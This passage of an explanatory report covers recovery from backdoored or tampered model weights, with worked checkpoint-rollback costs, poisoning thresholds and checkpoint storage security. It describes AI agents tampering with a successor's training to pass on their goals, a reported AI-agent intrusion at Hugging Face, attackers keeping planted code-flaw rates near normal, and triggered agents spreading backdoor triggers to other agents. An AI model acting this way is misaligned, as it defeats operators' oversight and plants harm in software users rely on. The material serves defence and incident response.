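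Banerjee and Aarne also count AI systems as possible attackers. An AI agent that helps to develop its successor could tamper with the successor's training to pass on its own goals. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models probably lacked the ability to do this, but the intrusion by AI agents at Hugging Face makes that judgement harder to rely on. Operators should limit such an agent's access as they would an employee's, and shouldn't let it approve changes to the model it is helping to build.

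### Harm that outlasts the model

Rollback only changes what the model does next. It can't retrieve credentials an agent has sent to an attacker or undo a decision someone made on the model's advice. The operator has to replace the credentials and tell the people affected.

Code is especially hard to clean up because a careful attacker will keep the overall rate of flaws close to normal. Suppose an agent made 100,000 changes to a company's software while running on altered weights. If 1% of changes usually contain a security flaw and the attacker raised this to 1.2%, the changes contain about 1,000 ordinary flaws and 200 planted ones. Reviewers have to check all 100,000 changes, though they don't need to tell the planted flaws from the ordinary ones, since both need fixing.

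Knowing the trigger can make this much easier. Banerjee doubts that testing would miss a backdoor that activates in all American code, as in the invented nine-month case. One that activates only on obscure text, such as "var_47", is easier to hide but affects only projects that contain that text. Staff could search for it and review those projects first.

A triggered agent might also spread the problem by including the trigger in messages to other agents built on the same model. Banerjee raises this possibility but hasn't fully examined it. If it happened, the operator would have to clear the agents' stored messages as well as restore their weights. Otherwise, an old message could activate any copy that still had the backdoor.

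The altered model may also have helped train its successor. Banerjee describes experiments on subliminal learning, in which researchers prompted a model to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. A second model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, though the sequences contained nothing about owls. Filtering text for suspicious content wouldn't stop this kind of transfer.

The effect appeared only when both models had the same base. Generating training data with a different base model would therefore prevent it, but flawed code and false statements in that data could still cause bad behaviour in any model trained on them. A developer who records which model wrote each piece of training data can remove everything the altered model produced. Any successor already trained on that material needs retraining from a checkpoint that predates it.

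### Tampering in month nine of a year's training

Suppose a developer trains a model for twelve months and saves a checkpoint at the end of each month. After release, investigators find that someone probably tampered with the weights in month nine. The obvious choice is to restart from the checkpoint saved at the end of month eight and repeat four months of training.

However, the investigators aren't certain when the tampering happened. They think there is a 70% chance it was in month nine, 20% for month eight, 7% for month seven and 3% for month six. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint repeats more work but is less likely to preserve the tampering.

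The expected loss, measured in months of training, is the number of months repeated plus the chance that the checkpoint is bad multiplied by the loss from choosing a bad checkpoint. If the developer noticed the mistake only after retraining and had to start again from the beginning, they would lose another 12 months. If the bad model reached users again, the harm might be equivalent to, say, 30 months of training.

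| Restart from the end of | Months repeated | Chance the checkpoint is bad | Expected cost if a mistake costs 12 months | Expected cost if it costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | 4 | 30% | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Month 7 | 5 | 10% | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Month 6 | 6 | 3% | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Month 5 | 7 | 0% | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The most recent verified version is the worst choice in both cases. Going back another month is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm from a mistake by more than the loss of a month's training. If the developer suspects poisoned data, it also has to remove that data before restarting training, or the new run will learn the same backdoor.

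Continuing to train the released model on clean data would be cheaper, but Souly and colleagues found that this weakened backdoors slowly and unevenly. Either way, the developer can't have a replacement within hours. Until the new run finishes, it has to offer an older model from a different run or restrict what the current one can do.

Better evidence about the date would save months of work, which is one reason to keep early checkpoints for later audit. If investigators know the trigger, they can try it on the saved checkpoints, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. They need at most four tests to find the first of the twelve checkpoints in which it works.

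That dates a direct edit to the weights to within a month, but poisoned data takes longer to have an effect. If an attacker spread 500 poisoned documents evenly over the year and the backdoor needed 250, the trigger would start working around month six, although the poisoning began in month one. The developer would also have to search the earlier data for the trigger.

Early checkpoints are also useful if nobody knows the trigger. Sun and colleagues' method needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, and better scanners may appear after release. A developer who kept only the final weights could run those scanners on the finished model but couldn't find out when it changed.

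Storing the checkpoints is affordable. If a model's weights take up a terabyte in a 16-bit format, a checkpoint that also holds everything needed to resume training might take up 7 terabytes, so twelve would need 84. Theft is a greater concern, because each late checkpoint is a nearly finished model. The developer should encrypt the checkpoints, keep them offline under the control of people outside the training team, and record their hashes in an outside log. It should keep them for as long as the model, or any successor trained on its outputs, remains in use.
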